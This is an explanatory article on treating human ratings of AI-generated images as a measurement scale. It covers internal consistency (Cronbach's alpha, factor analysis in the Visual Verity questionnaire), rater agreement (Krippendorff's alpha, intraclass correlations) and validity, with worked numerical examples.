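# Human Ratings of AI-Generated Images as a Measurement Scale: Internal Consistency, Rater Agreement and Validity

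## How people's ratings become a score for an image

A text-to-image generator, such as DALL·E, Stable Diffusion or GPT-Image, is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. No instrument measures how good such a picture is, so researchers who want to compare generators usually ask people. They give several generators the same prompts and have each person in a group of raters score each image on a few questions or statements, which survey researchers call items. A typical item is "The image is clear and sharp", scored from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers then average the answers into one number per image and name it after the attribute it is meant to measure, such as photorealism, image quality or match to the prompt. That attribute is called the construct.

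The method comes from psychology, where questionnaires have long produced scores for things like anxiety or job satisfaction. Image researchers have also borrowed psychologists' statistical checks, most commonly Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly the answers to different items go together. These checks don't fit image ratings exactly. Answers to an anxiety questionnaire vary by person and question, because people are describing themselves, but image ratings also vary by image. Much of the disagreement over whether image ratings form a proper scale comes from this difference.

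### What the raters answer

In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Otani and colleagues surveyed earlier work and found that many researchers measure fidelity, meaning how much an image looks like a real photo, and alignment, meaning how well it matches the text. Some studies use a single item for each. In *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards* (2026), which turned accident reports into pictures, the fidelity scale ran from "Looks like an AI-generated photo" to "Looks like a real photo", and the alignment scale ran from "Does not match at all" to "Matches exactly".

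The wording of these labels affects rater agreement a good deal. Otani and colleagues tested two wordings on 200 caption-image pairs, half of them with real photographs, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. With vague labels, agreement was 0.18 for fidelity and 0.07 for alignment. With more specific labels, it rose to 0.39 and 0.26, which is still low.

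Other researchers combine image quality and prompt match in one question. In *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), raters give a single mark for "overall quality", and a 5 requires both an outstanding picture and a perfect match to the prompt. If the prompt asks for a cat and the result is a beautiful picture of a dog, each rater has to decide for themselves what mark it deserves. The questionnaire in *Visual Verity in AI-Generated Imagery* (2024) instead has separate groups of items for photorealism, image quality and text-image alignment. The image-quality group covers clarity, vivid colour and the absence of distortions.

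### A block with three sides

Suppose that three raters score one image on four image-quality items, with these made-up answers:

| | Clear and sharp | Vivid colours | No distortions | Pleasant to look at | Rater's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.50 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.75 |
| Chloe | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Item's mean | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | **3.75** |

The image's score is 3.75, the same as if all three raters had answered exactly as Ben did. The average doesn't show that Ana's and Chloe's scores differ by a point and a half, or that the image is weakest on distortions.

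Stacking these tables, one for each image, gives a block of numbers with images along one side, raters along another and items along the third, and one rating in each cell. *TextCanvasBench* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, 2026) built a block of this kind to test how well nine generators render long passages of text in posters, slides and similar images. Each generator was given 100 prompts, which made 900 images. Three raters scored each image from 1 to 5 on four criteria (well-formed lettering, correct text, layout and style, and meaning), which made 10,800 scores. The raters for each image came from a group of six graduate students, so half of the cells in the full block are empty.

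To rank the generators, Zhaoqianqian and colleagues averaged the ratings over the three raters, then over the four criteria with equal weight, then over the 50 prompts in each language. Each generator's score in a language is therefore the average of 600 ratings.

Averaging over raters treats these students as stand-ins for other people who might have done the job. Averaging over items treats the four criteria as parts of one thing, and averaging over prompts treats these images as a fair sample of what the generator produces. Nearly every dispute about image ratings as a scale is about whether the researcher wants to generalize over raters, items or prompts. A designer who needs one picture for a poster wants to know whether other viewers would like that picture, while a developer who ranks generators needs the ranking to hold up on new prompts. The same block of ratings can serve the designer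 well and the developer badly.

### What the scores are for

The most visible use of ratings is to rank image generators, but researchers also use them to select images. In *Human-Centred Evaluation of Text-to-Image Generation Models for Self-expression of Mental Distress* (2025), participants rated how much each GPT-4o image helped them express what they felt, and chose the best one.

Human ratings are also used to test automatic metrics, programs that score images without human raters, and this less visible use probably has the widest effect. In *GenExam* (2025), five experts gave 250 images an overall mark from 1 to 10, and the researchers checked how closely four automatic scores followed those marks. A score from a language model acting as judge followed them well, but CLIP score, an older measure of how similar an image is to its text, did not. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues likewise compared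 their automatic ranking of the nine generators with the human one and found a rank correlation of 0.983, which means the rankings differed only in the order of two neighbouring generators. Once a metric has passed such a test, people use it on thousands of images that no rater will see, and any flaws in the human scores carry over to the metric's scores.

Most published rating studies used generators that are now out of date. OpenAI removed DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 from its API on 12 May 2026 (OpenAI, *Deprecations*) and scheduled the DALL·E tool in ChatGPT to end on 30 August 2026 (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*), although an undated page for Microsoft's *Bing Image Creator* still offers DALL·E 3. Generators in use in late 2026 include Nano-Banana-Pro, Seedream-5.0-Pro, Qwen-Image and Images 2.6, which OpenAI announced in November (OpenAI, *Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026). Generators are replaced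 quickly, and OpenAI will shut down GPT-Image-2, the top scorer in *TextCanvasBench*, in February 2027.

### True score, error and reliability

Psychologists start from a very simple model. The score that a researcher observes is the sum of a true score and an error:

X = T + E

The true score T is the average that an image would get if the researchers could repeat the rating exercise endlessly. The error E is whatever pushed the result up or down on this one occasion, such as a tired rater or a slip of the mouse. Errors average out to zero and have no correlation with the true scores, so the variances (the usual measure of spread) simply add up:

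Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E)

Reliability is the true share of the observed spread:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = 1 − Var(E) / Var(X)

If the scores of 100 images have a variance of 0.50, of which 0.40 is true variance and 0.10 is error, the reliability is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. The typical error on one image is the square root of 0.10, or about 0.32 points on the five-point scale. The typical error on the difference between two images is about 0.45 points, so a gap of 0.3 is weak evidence that their true scores differ, even at a reliability most researchers would consider acceptable.

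Suppose the same raters use the same items on images that all come from one excellent generator. The error variance is still 0.10, but the images differ less, and their true variance is also 0.10. Reliability drops to 0.50, although the questionnaire is the same. Reliability is a property of the scores from a particular set of images and raters. *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* (Tavakol and Dennick, 2011) makes the same point about alpha and advises researchers to calculate it each time instead of relying on a published value. This advice is especially important for image ratings, because a coefficient from a study of DALL·E 2 images describes a mix of good and bad pictures that today's generators may no longer produce.

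The model leaves open what counts as repeating the measurement. Suppose Ana, one of three raters, likes saturated colours. If the same three people rate the images each time, saturated images consistently score higher, and her taste becomes part of the true score. If each repetition uses three new people, her taste is error. The reliability therefore differs between the two cases, even though the formula is the same.

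### Reliability, agreement and validity

People often use these three words as if they were interchangeable, and an image study can do well on one and badly on another.

A set of scores is reliable if repeating the ratings would put the images in much the same order with much the same spacing. For example, average ratings are reliable if a second panel rates the same 100 images and the same ones get the highest averages.

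Agreement is the extent to which raters give the same image the same number. Suppose Ana rates three images 5, 4 and 3, and Chloe rates them 3, 2 and 1. They put the images in the same order, but Ana's ratings are always two points higher. This difference doesn't affect a ranking based on their averages, but it matters for a rule such as "publish every image with a 4 or more", because Ana would publish two of the three and Chloe none. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards* uses the simplest measure of agreement, the average gap in points between two raters of the same image. Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation are more elaborate measures of how consistently raters judge the same images.

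Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. If raters asked about realism reward sharpness instead, and any other panel would do the same, their scores will be reliable and the raters will agree with one another. But the scores will be a poor measure of photorealism, because a real, slightly blurred snapshot gets a 2 and a glossy computer rendering gets a 5. The study of mental distress had a similar problem with its automatic metric, which used the vision-language model BLIP-2 to measure how similar an image is to its text. The metric always gives the same score for the same image and text, but its correlation with the participants' own ratings of helpfulness was about 0.03. It may well be a fair measure of similarity, but it is a poor measure of helpfulness. Tavakol and Dennick note that an instrument must be reliable to be valid, but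 that being reliable does not make it valid.

### The formula for Cronbach's alpha

Nobody can observe true scores, and it is expensive to run a whole rating study twice. Cronbach's alpha, which the American psychometrician Lee Cronbach presented under that letter in 1951, gets around the problem by treating the items as repetitions of one another. One session is enough, which, as Tavakol and Dennick note, is a large part of its appeal. For a scale with k items,

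Cronbach's alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

where the total score is the sum of an image's answers on all k items. The idea is that the variance of a total consists of the variances of its parts plus everything that the parts share. If the items have nothing to do with one another, the total varies exactly as much as the items do separately, the fraction is 1, and the coefficient is 0. The more the items rise and fall together, the more the total varies and the smaller the fraction gets. The factor k/(k − 1) makes the coefficient reach 1 when all items give identical answers.

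If all items have the same variance, the formula shrinks to one that needs only the number of items and their average correlation r:

Cronbach's alpha = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Suppose the four image-quality items in the table each have a variance of 1 over a large set of images, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. The item variances add up to 4. The variance of the total is that 4 plus 0.5 for each of the 12 ordered pairs of items, or 10. So Cronbach's alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/10) = 0.80. The short formula also gives 4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 2/2.5 = 0.80.

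The coefficient depends heavily on the number of items. With the same correlation of 0.5, two items give 0.67 and eight give 0.89. Ten items with an average correlation of only 0.3 give 0.81, slightly more than the 0.80 from four items with a correlation of 0.5. The calculation uses only variances and correlations, not the wording of the items or the name of the scale. Even as an estimate of reliability, the coefficient is exact only under certain assumptions, chiefly that every item reflects the construct equally strongly.

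Cronbach's alpha is also harder to apply to image ratings because they have three dimensions: image, rater and item. The formula needs a flat table with one column per item and one row per thing measured. In psychology the rows are people, but a researcher with image ratings has to choose what they are. Averaging over the raters first leaves one row per image, or 900 rows for Zhaoqianqian and colleagues' data. Keeping each rater's ratings of each image as a separate row gives 2,700. Averaging cancels out much of the difference between raters before alpha is calculated, so the same 10,800 ratings can yield two quite different values.

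## The view that a tested questionnaire gives a reliable scale

Many researchers treat image ratings like any other psychological questionnaire. A team writes several statements for each attribute, collects answers, drops the statements that don't fit with the others and reports the internal consistency of the rest. By that standard, making up one question and averaging the answers is careless.

### Why ask more than one question

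The basic argument is that averaging several items reduces the effect of wording. Some raters agree that "the colours are vivid" as a compliment, and others agree because they find the colours garish, so each answer mixes an opinion of the picture with a reaction to the words. Suppose opinion accounts for 60% of the variance in answers to one item and reaction to the words for the other 40%. If a researcher averages four such items, and reactions to their wording are unrelated, the opinion variance stays at 60 while the wording variance falls from 40 to 10. Opinion then makes up 60/(60 + 10), or about 86%, of the variance. Wording matters in practice, since agreement between Otani and colleagues' raters more than doubled when the researchers changed the labels.

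Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025) turned this into general advice in *SPHERE*, an "evaluation card" or checklist for people who test AI systems. It covers what they are testing, how, with whom, for how long, and how they checked the test itself. The last part includes three kinds of reliability: results should stay the same over time, they should be consistent across versions of the test, and the questions in a group should measure the same concept (internal consistency). Ma and colleagues name Cronbach's alpha as a popular measure of internal consistency and suggest factor analysis for questions that researchers have written themselves.

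Few teams do any of this. Ma and colleagues reviewed 39 papers on systems built on language models and found that researchers who checked reliability almost always measured agreement between raters. Only one paper reported Cronbach's alpha. The review didn't cover image generators, although the card is meant for AI systems in general.

Asking more questions doesn't always change the result. *Grounding GUI Design in Computational Psychology* (2026) used a single question to measure how good wireframes (bare sketches of app screens) looked, then checked it by showing 15 of the 30 wireframes to new people. They answered both the original question and four items from an established questionnaire on visual aesthetics. Cronbach's alpha for the four items was 0.94, and both measures reproduced the earlier effect. The single question had been good enough, but the researchers needed a tested scale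 to find that out, so the result doesn't count against the people who recommend such scales.

### How factor analysis sorts the questions

Cronbach's alpha assumes that the items belong together. Researchers usually check this with factor analysis, which starts from the correlations between all pairs of items. Suppose people rate many pictures on two statements about realism and two about how well the picture matches its prompt. The two realism statements correlate at 0.7, as do the two prompt statements, but a realism statement and a prompt statement correlate at only 0.2. The simplest explanation is that the four answers reflect two separate opinions. With 15 items there are 105 correlations, which is too many to spot the groups by eye.

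Statisticians call the hidden opinions factors. An item's loading on a factor measures how strongly answers to that item follow the factor, from 0 for no connection to 1 for a perfect one. A factor's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it accounts for, in units of one item's variance. Researchers often discard factors with an eigenvalue below 1 because they account for less variance than a single item does.

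Researchers use exploratory factor analysis to find out from the data how many factors there are and which items belong to each. In a confirmatory factor analysis, they specify this structure beforehand, for example that items 1 to 5 reflect only realism, and then check how closely the model reproduces the observed correlations. If two items have loadings of 0.8 and 0.9 on the same factor, their correlation should be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so an observed correlation of 0.40 would mean the model is wrong somewhere. The check is most informative on new answers, because an exploratory analysis picks up some of the chance patterns in the answers it is run on.

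### How Aziz and her colleagues tested Visual Verity

*Visual Verity in AI-Generated Imagery*, by Memoona Aziz and three colleagues, is the fullest attempt to apply this procedure to ratings of generated images. The team wrote 15 items, five each for photorealism, image quality and text-image alignment. The photorealism items include "The textures in the image look natural and real", and the alignment items include "The image perfectly aligns with the given caption". Raters answered on the usual five-point agreement scale.

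The team took 20 captioned photographs from MS COCO, a large public collection, and used the captions to generate images with DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3, GLIDE (an early OpenAI generator) and Stable Diffusion. They resized every image to 299 by 299 pixels. They recruited 350 people through the online platform Prolific. Each person rated one photograph and four generated images in random order, without knowing where any of them came from, and had to spend at least two minutes on each.

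The exploratory step used a sample of 200 and included both photographs and DALL·E images. It produced three factors that matched the intended groups, with eigenvalues of 7.276, 1.787 and 1.077. The team deleted two items because they loaded on more than one factor. With the remaining 13 items, Cronbach's alpha was 0.923 for photorealism, 0.925 for alignment and 0.884 for quality.

The confirmatory step used a sample of 300, with the other three kinds of image. All 13 items had loadings between 0.833 and 0.944 on their own factor. Cronbach's alpha was 0.931 for photorealism, 0.940 for image quality and 0.952 for text-image alignment. (The running text of the paper has the last two the wrong way round, but the loadings fit the order given here.)

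High coefficients don't show that the three subscales measure different things, so the team also calculated discriminant ratios. These divide the average correlation between items from two different subscales by the average correlation between items within them. A ratio near 1 means that the two subscales are hard to tell apart. The ratio was 0.526 for photorealism with alignment, 0.65 for quality with alignment and 0.771 for photorealism with quality. All three are below the usual limit of 0.90 and the stricter limit of 0.85. Photorealism and quality still overlap a lot. The loadings imply average correlations of about 0.73 among the photorealism items and 0.80 among the quality items, so the average correlation between a photorealism item and a quality item is about 0.59.

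### The subscales rank the sources differently

The average scores from the 350 participants are better evidence for the questionnaire than any of these coefficients:

| | Photorealism | Image quality | Text-image alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 4.06 | 3.57 | 4.07 |
| DALL·E 2 | 3.63 | 3.91 | 3.11 |
| Stable Diffusion | 3.30 | 3.73 | 3.22 |
| DALL·E 3 | 2.75 | 3.98 | 3.65 |
| GLIDE | 2.04 | 2.10 | 2.03 |

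Photographs came first on photorealism and fourth on quality, while DALL·E 3 came fourth on photorealism and first on quality. People who answered every question according to how much they liked the picture would not have produced this pattern. The pattern also fits the glossy, illustrated look of DALL·E 3 images. The exception is GLIDE, which came last on everything by a wide margin.

Other evidence supports the quality result. The team measured the photographs as less bright and less vibrant than the images from any of the four generators. Raters seem to have noticed, since 27% strongly agreed that the photographs had vibrant, lifelike colours, compared with 48% for each version of DALL·E. In a separate preregistered experiment by McCray, Ağaoğlu and colleagues, 817 American adults rated AI-generated profile pictures as higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people.

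Image shape may have affected the comparison with photographs in *Visual Verity in AI-Generated Imagery*. Most MS COCO photographs aren't square, while image generators usually produce square images. The paper describes the resizing but doesn't mention cropping. If the resizing squeezed the photographs into squares, it distorted only the photographs, which could have lowered their quality ratings.

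### The two deleted items

One of the two deleted statements, "The image has no visible artifacts or distortions", was the only one about the defects that image generators were best known for, such as hands with six fingers. The other, "The image misses some details mentioned in the caption", was the only one for which agreement meant a lower opinion of the image.

Without a reverse-worded item, careless answers look like consistent ones. A rater who clicks "somewhat agree" fifteen times contradicts themselves on the reverse-worded item, but on the other items they appear to hold a steady, favourable opinion. Enough raters like this will raise Cronbach's alpha.

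The loss of the artifact item may matter more, because the quality score now covers only sharpness, colour, resolution and general satisfaction. Photographs have no generator artifacts, so this could have been their best item. Keeping it probably wouldn't have changed the main result. DALL·E 3 leads the photographs by 0.41 on the average of four items, or 1.64 points in total, so the photographs would have needed a 1.64-point lead on the fifth item to draw level. That is more than their lead of 1.31 on photorealism. They would have needed a lead of only 0.64 to match Stable Diffusion, which seems quite possible.

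The team could give a good reply to both complaints. Artifacts make a picture look both less real and less well made, so an item about them blurs two subscales that the team wants to keep apart. Raters could still mark a picture down for a six-fingered hand when they rated their satisfaction with it. Reverse-worded items also cause trouble in many questionnaires, because hurried people miss the negative word and answer the wrong way round. And the team had a principled reason for the deletions, which isn't always the case. *The Effect of Photorealism Consistency between the Virtual Hands and Environment* (2026), a virtual-reality experiment, dropped one question because this raised Cronbach's alpha from 0.57 to 0.70, and another that ran against the rest of its scale, which raised that scale's alpha from 0.43 to 0.59.

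This reply would be more convincing if the team had applied its rule evenly. It kept the item about textures, which loaded 0.872 on photorealism and 0.677 on quality, and the item about overall satisfaction, which loaded 0.871 on quality and 0.652 on photorealism. The team's table lists only the 13 items it kept, so readers can't see how much worse the two deleted items were.

### Questions that are nearly the same

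A Cronbach's alpha of 0.952 is very high for a subscale of only four items. Solving 0.952 = 4r/(1 + 3r) gives an average correlation between items of r ≈ 0.83, about what one would expect from asking people the same thing in slightly different words. The alignment items come close to doing this, since it is hard to imagine a picture that "perfectly aligns with the given caption" without being "a true representation" of it. Tavakol and Dennick warn that very high values can be a sign of redundant items, and they mention 0.90 as a recommended maximum. Near-duplicate items may also have correlated errors, which violates one of the assumptions behind the coefficient.

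Many raters seem to have treated the questions about resolution and overall satisfaction as the same question. Every image had the same number of pixels, but 42% of raters strongly agreed that the resolution of the DALL·E 3 images met their expectations, compared with 29% for the photographs and 7% for GLIDE. For GLIDE, the answers on resolution were almost identical to those on overall satisfaction. On both items, 54% strongly disagreed and 26% somewhat disagreed. Raters may instead have been reacting to blur, which has little to do with the pixel count, but this seems less likely.

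*Global-Local Image Perceptual Score (GLIPS)* (Aziz, Rehman and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper about an automatic metric, reports the average for each photorealism item from the same 350 participants. The five sources came in the same order on all five items. Photographs beat DALL·E 2 by about half a point on four items but by only 0.13 on the item about lighting and shadows, so a team that had asked only about lighting would have concluded that DALL·E 2's images were almost as realistic as photographs. A defender of the questionnaire could fairly say that a good scale should look like this, with items that agree overall but still add information.

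The mix of images also raised the coefficients. Cronbach's alpha for quality rose from 0.884 in the exploratory sample to 0.940 in the confirmatory one, and only the confirmatory sample included GLIDE. A generator that scores low on every item strengthens the correlations between items, which raises alpha. Going by the averages in the table, differences between sources add a variance of about 0.03 to the quality scores for photographs and DALL·E 2, and about 0.70 to those for the other three generators.

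The alignment score still has some use, because averaging four near-duplicate items reduces the effect of slips and inattention and takes each rater only a few extra clicks. But the 0.952 isn't evidence that the four items cover everything that matters about the match between a picture and its caption, since four paraphrases of a single item would get a similar value.

### What counted as a case

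The most basic gap is that *Visual Verity in AI-Generated Imagery* does not make clear what the 200 and the 300 are. The team calls the first group "participants", but the two groups add up to 500 and the team reports recruiting only 350 people. It may have recruited other people for the validation, or some people may have been in both groups. A case could also be one person's ratings of one picture, which would fit the numbers well. If 100 people each rated one image from each of the five sources, there would be 200 cases for photographs and one version of DALL·E combined, and 300 for the other three generators.

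If so, the confirmatory step tested the model on new pictures but not on new people, and the 500 cases were not independent of one another. The definition of a case also matters, because a coefficient can describe differences between people, pictures or generators. The team could reasonably answer that the same three groups of items appeared in both samples, with different kinds of image, which would be unlikely if the groups were an accident of one sample. The team has also published the ratings, so other researchers can rerun the analysis with their own definition of a case.

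The confirmatory step is also weaker than its name suggests. The team used partial least squares, which builds a score from each group of items and then measures how closely each item follows that score. The team reports no figure for how well the three-factor model reproduces the correlations among all 13 items, which is the main thing a confirmatory analysis is supposed to test.

### Later questionnaires

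No independent team appears to have revalidated Visual Verity by December 2026. The clearest further uses are by the team that developed it. Aziz's thesis at Western University in Canada, *Assessment of AI-Generated Images Using Computational Metrics and Human Centric Analysis*, drew on a validated human study of photorealism and image quality. In the companion paper, Aziz and colleagues used the photorealism scores to tune their automatic metric. They chose a setting that brought the metric close to the human averages for four generators, then reported how close it came to those same averages.

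Other researchers still write or adapt their own questions. *Investigating the Effect of Prior Exposure and Fidelity on Quality and Realism* (2025), a study of objects in virtual reality, reported that no standardized questionnaire for perceived realism existed. It adapted items from a questionnaire that mainly measures presence, the feeling of being inside a virtual scene.

The newest example, *User acceptance of AI-generated cinematic concept art* (Luo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), improves on Visual Verity in several ways. The researchers made 60 pictures of science-fiction and fantasy film scenes with Midjourney v5.2. They recruited 400 people in China and South Korea, half of them with a background in design, and kept the answers of 384. Each person saw 20 of the pictures. The questionnaire had 20 items, four each on visual reasonability (whether space, light and proportions make sense),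 narrative potential, aesthetic appeal, immersion and overall acceptance.

Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.742 for aesthetic appeal to 0.837 for immersion. These values are lower than Visual Verity's, but they imply average correlations between items of only about 0.42 to 0.56, so the items are much less like paraphrases. For instance, "Color and texture choices enhance the experience" and "It feels like an intentional and crafted work of art" belong to the same group but are about different things. Luo and colleagues' model also fitted well by the usual rules of thumb. Its comparative fit index was 0.964, where 1 is a perfect fit, and its root mean square error of approximation was 0.041, where 0 is a perfect fit.

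Their test was weaker than that of Aziz's team in one respect. They ran the exploratory and confirmatory analyses on the same 384 people, and a model is more likely to fit the answers that suggested it than new ones. But they were clear about what counted as a case. They first averaged each person's ratings over the 20 pictures, so each of the 384 cases is a person, and the analysis does not include individual pictures.

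## The view that raters must agree with one another

Luo and colleagues' analysis compares people, whereas the usual view in computer vision and language research is that a rating study should compare images, with the raters as the measuring instrument. If two thermometers in the same glass of water read 20 and 35 degrees, nobody would report the average, 27.5. On this view, a researcher whose raters give the same image a 2 and a 5 has the same problem, so the first check on any rating study is whether different people give the same image the same score.

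A high Cronbach's alpha across items can't replace a check of whether raters agree, because one person's answers to four items about image quality can be perfectly consistent with one another even if nobody else sees the image that way.

### Why Otani and colleagues wanted agreement figures

*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* made this case for image generators in 2023. Otani and colleagues reviewed 37 text-to-image papers, mostly from the main computer vision conferences of 2017 to 2022. Only 20 included human evaluation. Of those, 18 gave the number of images judged, but only four gave the number of ratings per image. None reported how well the raters agreed, so readers couldn't tell whether a generator's average score reflected a shared judgement or noise.

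Otani and colleagues showed that the choice of raters can change both agreement and scores. They gave the same 200 caption-image pairs to different groups of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One group only had to be adults with a long record of approved work. Their agreement on fidelity was 0.11, and they gave Stable Diffusion's images an average of 3.81 and real photographs 4.78. Another group consisted of "Masters", workers whom Amazon has singled out for good performance. Their agreement was 0.53, and they gave Stable Diffusion's images 2.65 and the photographs 4.58. The gap between real and generated images was about 1 point in the first group and 1.9 in the second.

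The first group also worked about twice as fast, with a median of 12 seconds per task against 25, which suggests that many of its members weren't looking carefully. The Masters were much better at telling the real photographs from the generated images. This is an independent check on their accuracy, which agreement alone doesn't prove, since a small set of experienced workers can share a habit.

### How Krippendorff's alpha works

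These agreement figures are values of Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

Krippendorff's alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

For ratings on a numerical scale, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same image. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the study, regardless of image. If people rated at random, two ratings of the same image would differ as much as two ratings of different images, and the coefficient would be about 0.

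Suppose Ana gives four images 5, 4, 2 and 1, and Ben gives them 4, 4, 3 and 1. The squared differences are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the observed disagreement is their mean, 0.5. The eight ratings form 28 pairs, whose squared differences add up to 128, so the expected disagreement is 128/28, or 4.57. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − 0.5/4.57 = 0.89.

Now suppose they rate four images from a better generator. Ana gives 5, 4, 5 and 4, and Ben gives 4, 4, 5 and 5. The squared gaps are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the observed disagreement is again 0.5. But because all eight ratings are 4s and 5s, the expected disagreement is only 16/28, or 0.57, and the coefficient falls to 0.125. Ana and Ben agree as closely as before, but the images now differ so little that this agreement is only slightly better than chance.

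A low value can therefore come from careless raters or from similar images, and both may have affected Otani and colleagues' main study. They collected three ratings per image for four generators and for real photographs, using 1,000 captions from MS COCO. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 for fidelity and 0.48 for alignment. On DrawBench, a set of 200 deliberately hard prompts, alpha fell to 0.13 and 0.19. They suggest that raters struggled to judge prompts with long text, rare words and misspellings. But the DrawBench set contained no real photographs, which had scored highest in the COCO set. Leaving them out reduces the spread of scores, which would have lowered alpha even if the raters had found the prompts easy.

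Newer studies often report higher agreement. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues briefed their six graduate students together, then had them score alone without seeing the generators' names or one another's scores. They measured agreement with the ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha, which treats two scores as further apart when more ratings fall between them. Alpha ranged from 0.62 to 0.78 across the four criteria and two languages. Agreement was highest in both languages on whether the letters were well formed, and lowest on layout and style, even though the students were told to ignore their own taste.

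Krippendorff suggested relying on data with values above 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80. Seven of the eight values in *TextCanvasBench* fall in the tentative range and one is below it. The wide range of generators probably also raised agreement. On the benchmark's automatic score for meaning, the weakest generator got about 4 out of 100 and the strongest got 99. Students can easily agree that an unreadable poster is worse than a perfect one, so these values are weaker evidence of how well they would agree on images from the best three generators.

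### The choices behind an intraclass correlation

The other common measure, the intraclass correlation (ICC), applies the reliability ratio to raters. It splits the variance of the ratings into three parts. The image variance comes from real differences between images, and the rater variance comes from some people being stricter than others overall. The residual variance is everything else, such as rating mistakes and one person's dislike of one picture. The ICC is the image variance divided by the sum of the image variance and some of the rest.

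How much of the rest to include is up to the researcher. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass correlations*, gave guidelines for choosing among six forms. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* (2022), list ten. For a panel of k raters who all rate every image, the two most useful are:

absolute agreement: ICC(A,k) = image variance / (image variance + (rater variance + residual variance)/k)

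consistency: ICC(C,k) = image variance / (image variance + residual variance/k)

Setting k to 1 gives the reliability of a single rater, and a larger k gives the reliability of the average of k raters. A researcher who uses a panel's average should report the reliability of that average, but anyone who plans to collect one rating per image needs the single-rater reliability.

The two formulas differ only in the rater variance. Take the earlier example in which Ana rates three images 5, 4 and 3 and Chloe rates them 3, 2 and 1. The image variance is 1, the rater variance is 2 and the residual variance is 0. The consistency ICC is a perfect 1. The absolute-agreement ICC is 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33 for one rater and 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50 for the average of two. Krippendorff's alpha for the same six ratings is 0, because the average squared difference between two ratings of the same image is the same as between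 any two ratings in the set.

Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend comparing all the single-rater versions of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). If they are nearly equal, no rater is systematically stricter than the others. A consistency ICC well above the absolute-agreement ICC is a sign that some raters are.

Researchers also have to decide whether their conclusions apply only to the raters in the study (fixed raters) or to raters in general (random raters). Ten Hove and colleagues argue that raters should seldom, if ever, count as fixed. This suits image ratings, where the raters usually stand in for other viewers. The coefficients for fixed raters also require a separate estimate of each rater's reaction to each image. Researchers can only get this estimate by having people rate the same images more than once or by assuming that there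 are no such reactions.

Many researchers confuse the choice between fixed and random raters with the one between consistency and agreement, according to ten Hove and colleagues. The terms are also easy to mix up. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, call their model "mixed", the usual name for one with fixed raters, but explain that both the faces and the raters are samples from larger populations, which would make the raters random.

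Ten Hove and colleagues raise the more serious concern that the same dataset can show anything from poor to almost perfect agreement, depending on the coefficient. Researchers who want to promote a rating method could report whichever coefficient makes it look best. Ten Hove and colleagues propose choosing the coefficient in advance, according to how the researcher will use the ratings.

### From one rater to a panel

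The link between one rater and an average is an old formula called the Spearman–Brown rule. Suppose the total variance of one person's ratings is 1, and the share due to the images is r. The other 1 − r is error. As with averaging over items, the shared part stays the same when a researcher averages k raters, and the variance of independent errors falls to (1 − r)/k. The reliability of the average is therefore

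r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

For r = 0.5, three raters give 1.5/2 = 0.75 and ten give 5/5.5 = 0.91.

Ma, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Presence Is Not Faithfulness*, provide a good test of the rule because they report both values. They studied whether generators take figures of speech literally, for example by drawing actual arrows when a prompt describes birds as "black arrows". To check their automatic score, they had 12 people rate 30 images on the same four questions that the automatic judge answered. The absolute-agreement ICC was 0.784 for one rater and 0.978 for the average of 12. The rule gives

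12 × 0.784 / (1 + 11 × 0.784) = 9.408 / 9.624 = 0.978

so the second figure adds no new information about the raters. It's the first figure with the panel size built in. Three raters would already have reached 0.92.

The 0.784 is impressive by itself. The questions probably helped, since each had four answer options written for that prompt and checked by people, which leaves less room for taste than a question about overall quality. But the estimate comes from only 30 images, so it is less certain than three decimal places suggest. The 0.978 is the right figure for Ma, Yang and Chen's purpose, because they compared their automatic score with the average of all 12 people. A team that copied their questions but hired one rater per image should expect 0.784 at best.

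### Cronbach's alpha with raters as the items

The Spearman–Brown rule is the same as the short formula for Cronbach's alpha, except that r is the average correlation between raters instead of items. Researchers therefore often calculate Cronbach's alpha as if the raters were questions, with one rater in each column of the table and one image in each row.

The result is exactly the consistency ICC for the average. Let I be the image variance and E the residual variance. Each rater's column has a variance of I + E. How strict a rater is doesn't affect this, because adding the same number to every rating in a column leaves its variance unchanged. The k columns together have a variance of k(I + E). In the total over all raters, the shared image part is k times as large, so its variance is k²I, while the independent errors add up to kE. Putting these into the formula for Cronbach's alpha gives

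k/(k − 1) × (1 − (kI + kE)/(k²I + kE)) = kI/(kI + E) = I/(I + E/k)

which is ICC(C,k). So Cronbach's alpha across raters measures the reliability of a panel's average and ignores differences in strictness.

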